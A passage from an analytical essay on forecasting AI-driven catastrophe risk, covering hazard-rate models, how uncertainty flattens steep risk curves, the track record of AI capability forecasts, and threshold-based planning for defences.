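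The argument therefore depends on where the ceiling is. One commenter on the post agreed that AI would follow an S-curve but expected it to level off far above human ability. Neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, far more slowly than computers run, and the birth canal limits the size of the human brain. People also learn from much less data than AI systems, which shows that better learning methods are possible. AI's recent solutions to long-standing mathematical problems suggest that, in mathematics at least, the post's ceiling is too low. But mathematics doesn't require laboratory work, so the point about slow experiments remains serious for biology, where an attacker may have to test a new agent.

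A ceiling on the best systems also would not stop older ones from becoming cheaper and more widely available. If the ceiling were above the dangerous level, the number of actors with dangerous capabilities could keep rising after the best systems stopped improving.

### What uncertainty does to a steep curve

So far we have treated each model as if a forecaster were certain of it. Suppose instead that a forecaster has 20% confidence in a model in which the hazard rate starts at 1% a year and doubles every two years, and 80% confidence in one in which it stays at 0.1% a year. The overall probability of catastrophe is the average of the two models' probabilities, weighted by the forecaster's confidence in each.

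| Year | Probability of catastrophe so far, steep model | Flat model | Overall | Confidence in the steep model if nothing has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 4 | 8% | 0.4% | 2% | 19% |
| 8 | 35% | 0.8% | 8% | 14% |
| 12 | 84% | 1.2% | 18% | 4% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 1.6% | 21% | under 0.1% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 3.0% | 22% | under 0.1% |

Under the steep model, catastrophe is nearly certain within 16 years, but the overall probability levels off a little above 20%. A forecast of near-certain catastrophe therefore requires near-certainty that the model is right. A 20% chance of a global catastrophe would still justify a great deal of precaution.

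Each quiet year shifts confidence towards the flat model, but some years shift it much more than others. Four quiet years lower confidence in the steep model by only about one percentage point, because they are also likely under that model. The evidence becomes strong only if the world survives the years when the steep model's predicted risk is high. The long quiet period since 1945 is also likely under steep curves, so it is only weak evidence against them.

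Viewed from year 0, the overall hazard rate rises from about 0.3% a year to about 3% around year 10, then falls back towards 0.1%, although neither model contains a falling hazard. The rate falls because a world that has survived that long is probably one where the flat model was right. Statisticians know this effect from the study of lifetimes. *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) notes that if a population contains two groups, each with its own constant death rate, the overall death rate falls because the frailer members die first. *The LR1 Lifetime Distribution* (2026) shows that the overall rate need not rise even when the rate in one part of the population does.

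These calculations assume that the steep model's date is fixed. After years without a catastrophe, its supporters could lower p, the yearly chance that each actor causes one, which would move the predicted date later. That may be reasonable, since nobody knows p, but if they can always move the date, survival alone cannot test the model.

Uncertainty about the doubling time has a different effect, because it spreads out the danger. In the corrected version of Shovelain and Turchin's model, suppose the number of capable actors is equally likely to double every two, three or four years. With each doubling time, the cumulative probability rises from 10% to 90% in these years of the model:

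| Doubling time | Reaches 10% | Reaches 50% | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 24 | 29 | 33 |
| Three years | 34 | 42 | 47 |
| Four years | 43 | 54 | 61 |
| Unknown, each equally likely | 27 | 41 | 57 |

The dangerous period now lasts three decades instead of one. If one of these doubling times is right, the danger will still arrive fairly suddenly. The curve is gentler because the forecaster doesn't know which doubling time is right, and a planner who expected risk to grow that gradually could be unprepared.

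Real uncertainty is probably wider than forecasters think. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked people for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answers to questions about future AI. Many of the ranges were so narrow and so different that on one question at most half could be right (Carlini 2025, *Forecasting AI 2025 update*). Experts make the same mistake. Cotra's January forecast of time horizons had a 60% range of only 15 to 40 hours, far below the figure that Cotra expected soon afterwards (Planned Obsolescence 2026).

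### Two kinds of variation in p

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* claims that any spread around the average p lowers the chance of survival. Cases where all actors share one uncertain level of risk, as copies of one AI model do, are an exception, and the effect can be large.

Take 1,000 actors over one year, with an average p of one in 1,000:

| How p varies | Chance of surviving the year |
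|---|---|
| Every actor has p = 0.001 | 36.8% |
| Half the actors have p = 0 and half have p = 0.002 | slightly lower, still 36.8% when rounded |
| One actor has p = 1 and the rest have p = 0 | 0% |
| All have the same p, equally likely to be 0 or 0.002 | 56.8% |

In the second and third rows, the world contains a mixture of actors, and survival requires all of them to refrain. The chance of survival is the product of their chances of refraining, which for a given average is highest when those chances are equal. Differences between actors therefore lower the chance of survival, but only by a tiny amount unless a few actors are extremely dangerous.

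In the last row, the world is either entirely safe or twice as dangerous as average, so the chance of survival is the average of 100% and 13.5%. The safe case raises the chance of survival more than the dangerous case lowers it, because extra danger matters less once survival is already unlikely. The effect on lifetimes is even larger. This civilisation's median lifetime is about eight months if p is known to be 0.001, but with the shared uncertainty its chance of survival never falls below 50%.

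This comparison holds the average p fixed, but in practice uncertainty often raises the average. Suppose a forecaster's best guess for p is one in 100,000, but she considers values ten times higher and ten times lower just as likely. The average of the three is 3.7 in 100,000, because the high value raises the average far more than the low one reduces it. The cumulative probability of catastrophe after 1,000 actor-years is then 3.5%, compared with 1% using the best guess alone. After a million actor-years it is 88%, compared with almost 100% using the best guess. Shared uncertainty therefore raises the estimated risk in the near term but lowers it in the long term.

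### How have forecasts of AI fared?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared AI forecasts with 18 months of results and reported that most forecasters had expected too little progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

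| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, higher than most) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
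| AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Even *AI 2027*, with its accelerating curve, underestimated one important measure, revenue. It put the largest AI company's annual revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Overall, progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, which makes *AI 2027* one of the more accurate forecasts.

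Todd says the misses were partly due to the difficulty of telling trends apart. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. That figure can be a sensible average and still be wrong whichever trend continues. Todd also forgot that on a logarithmic scale a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%.

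The misses are not independent, because the same burst of progress caused most of them. Over shorter periods, forecasters have sometimes done well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a hacking test, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. The record is a good reason not to assume that AI progress is about to slow down, but it can't show which curve progress will follow over the next decade.

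The forecasting record is much weaker evidence about catastrophe, because nearly all these questions concern capability, which is only the first step towards it. Nobody has scored forecasts of the later steps, such as the number of capable actors or the strength of defences. Results can differ greatly from one step to the next. In Todd's results, AI exceeded expectations on nearly every test of ability, yet its effects on total output and employment have stayed small, as most forecasters expected.

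Fast progress should still raise confidence in a steep model of risk if that model predicted it better than the alternatives did. Suppose progress this fast had an 80% chance under the steep model and a 40% chance under the flat one. A forecaster who began with 20% confidence in the steep model would then raise it to 33%. If the flat model combined rapid progress with defences that kept up, and so also gave an 80% chance, the forecaster's confidence would not change.

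### Using the models without trusting the date

A model can be useful to planners even if its date is unreliable. They can treat several curves as scenarios and look for precautions that make sense in most of them. Disease monitoring, for example, is worth having whether the danger arrives in ten years or fifty, and it also helps against natural epidemics. Planners need much better evidence for a curve before adopting a precaution that helps only if that curve is right.

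Planners can also agree in advance on thresholds that would trigger action. If preparing a defence takes L years and the hazard doubles every D years, the threshold should be 2^(−L/D) times the highest tolerable level. For a six-year response and a two-year doubling time, that is one eighth. If the hazard doubles every year, it is one sixty-fourth, and the hazard may be almost undetectable at that level.

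Nobody can observe the hazard rate directly, so the thresholds have to use measurable outcomes, such as novices completing laboratory tasks in a controlled trial or AI systems breaking into networks with active defenders. Success rates on complete attacks can jump suddenly, as they did in AISI's tests, so tests of complete attacks may give little warning. Tracking the separate steps of an attack would give more warning.

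Sensitivity tests show which assumptions most affect the date. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time in the corrected model, which starts with one capable actor, a p of one in 100,000 and a two-year doubling time.

| Change | Year when probability reaches 50% | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 9 |
| p is ten times smaller | 36 | 9 |
| Actors double every four years | 54 | 18 |
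| Actors stop increasing at 10,000 | 31 | 23 |
| Actors stop increasing at 1,000 | 86 | 220 |

In this model, a low ceiling on the number of capable actors changes the date even more than a slower doubling time does, so researchers would learn more about the date by finding out what limits that number than by refining p.

The shape of the curve needs testing too, preferably against data not used to fit it. Nguyen and Fithian did this for METR's horizons by repeatedly leaving out a fifth of the data and predicting it from the rest. This works well for choosing between measurements of existing AI models, but a forecast of dates needs a harder test, where the modeller leaves out the most recent years and tries to predict them. Even a curve that eventually fails can pass this test for a long time, as von Foerster's would have. If the predicted date keeps getting later as new data arrive, planners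 should stop relying on it.
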